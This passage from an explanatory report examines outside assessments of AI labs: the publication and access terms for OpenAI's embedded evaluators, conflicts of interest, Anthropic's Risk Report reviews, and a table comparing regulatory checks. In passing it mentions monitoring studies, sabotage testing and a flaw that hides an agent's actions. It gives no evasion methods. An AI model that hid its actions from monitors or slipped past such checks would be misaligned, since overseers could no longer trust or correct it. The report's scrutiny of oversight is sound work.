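| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
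| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

#### What the assessors may publish

Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer's terms.

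The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep a true account from the public if there is no written record of it.

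Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help assessors find their blind spots.

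OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These replies are reasonable for a trial, but the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised.

#### Who might be reluctant to criticise

Goodfire has the most visible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work. The refusal is modest evidence of independence, but Goodfire's role matters more. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, so it is useful for fixing problems but poorly placed to hold OpenAI to account.

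Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during work with outsiders. All three argue that the new rules make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a reason to resent the company, but they also have recent inside knowledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more.

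OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest in early 2027 if it goes ahead with a second study, which would cover how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions.

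### Reviews of Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. METR's 11-week study of the pace of Anthropic's research already gives some idea of what such access can achieve, because it addressed a question that one of Anthropic's thresholds depended on. OpenAI's first four projects concern narrower technical claims.

Anthropic also has outsiders review its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer, so executives cannot pick someone friendly on their own. The company must also disclose every redaction in a public report, so readers at least know where something is missing.

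These reviews are the most direct check so far on how a company interprets a vague threshold. Without METR's review of the August report, readers would have had only Anthropic's description of a close result on AI research. But Anthropic did not have to accept METR's view.

METR applied a similar method to more than one developer for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, independent of releases, so that launch dates don't limit the time for the work. However, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

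### Following the rules and accepting the risk

An auditor who checks procedure and an expert who judges risk can examine the same release and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose Heron's developer promised to run a laboratory trial, have the risk officer review it and publish the result, and then did all three. The auditor finds full compliance. The expert finds that the model is dangerous, because its safeguards fail against a common jailbreak, and that the trial had only 20 participants, far too few to detect even a large effect.

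An auditor could also record a violation when a company's decision made its model safer. For example, the company might have skipped a test it had promised because a better one had become available.

Illinois requires compliance audits, and Anthropic's roughly annual outside review also checks whether the company follows its procedures. METR's reviews of the Risk Reports and Apollo's work at OpenAI examine the risk itself. Procedural checks are easier to standardise because an auditor can look for a signature or a date. They also help prevent hurried testing, since a record of when each test began and ended is hard to dispute.

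Neither laws nor outside assessors settle how much risk is acceptable. METR can conclude that a risk is low, but someone still has to decide whether it is low enough for people who never agreed to bear it. No company has stated a full risk tolerance, so assessors have no agreed limit to judge their estimates against, and the company's executives still make that decision.

### Access and standards

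An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its criticism in order to be invited back. The company also chooses which records the assessor sees. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI can restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property.

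Developers have good reasons to limit assessors' access in some ways. According to The Straits Times, they worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and a careless assessor could also expose model weights or details about weapons. These risks justify controlling devices and vetting people, but they are a weaker reason to restrict which employees an assessor may question. Someone who has already seen the source code learns few additional secrets by asking employees whether staff followed the rules.

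A legal right of access would make assessors less dependent on developers, and Illinois will provide one for auditors from 2028. But the developer will still hire the auditor, and could choose one known for being easy to satisfy. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, but they work within detailed accounting standards and can lose their licence or be sued if they approve false accounts. AI auditing has no comparable body of rules.

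The lack of standards can also make findings inconsistent. An accountant can check a company's revenue against an agreed definition, but two qualified assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a monitoring system is adequate. If Illinois's first auditors each develop their own methods, a pass from one may mean much less than a pass from another. The summer's pilot at OpenAI suggests that assessors don't need to wait for perfect standards, because a flaw that hides an agent's actions is a problem under any standard. While standards are immature, though, a clean result deserves less trust.

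The table compares the main checks by how far each one limits the three weaknesses.

| Check | Self-revision | Vague thresholds | Hurried testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York from 2027 | Partly: companies must explain material changes but need no approval | Weakly: companies choose the wording | Partly: results due by launch, but no minimum time |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Weakly: the company can still rewrite the text | Weakly, unless auditors report unclear promises | Partly: auditors can find skipped tests, usually after launch |
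| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly: reasons recorded and updates sent to the AI Office | More strongly: measurable levels and a duty beyond the company's text | Partly: outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Weakly: they test specific claims about safety | Partly: weeks or months of work, but no power to delay a launch |
| Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Weakly: reviewers can criticise a change | More strongly: a public second opinion, which Anthropic can reject | Weakly: reviews follow the reports, not each launch |
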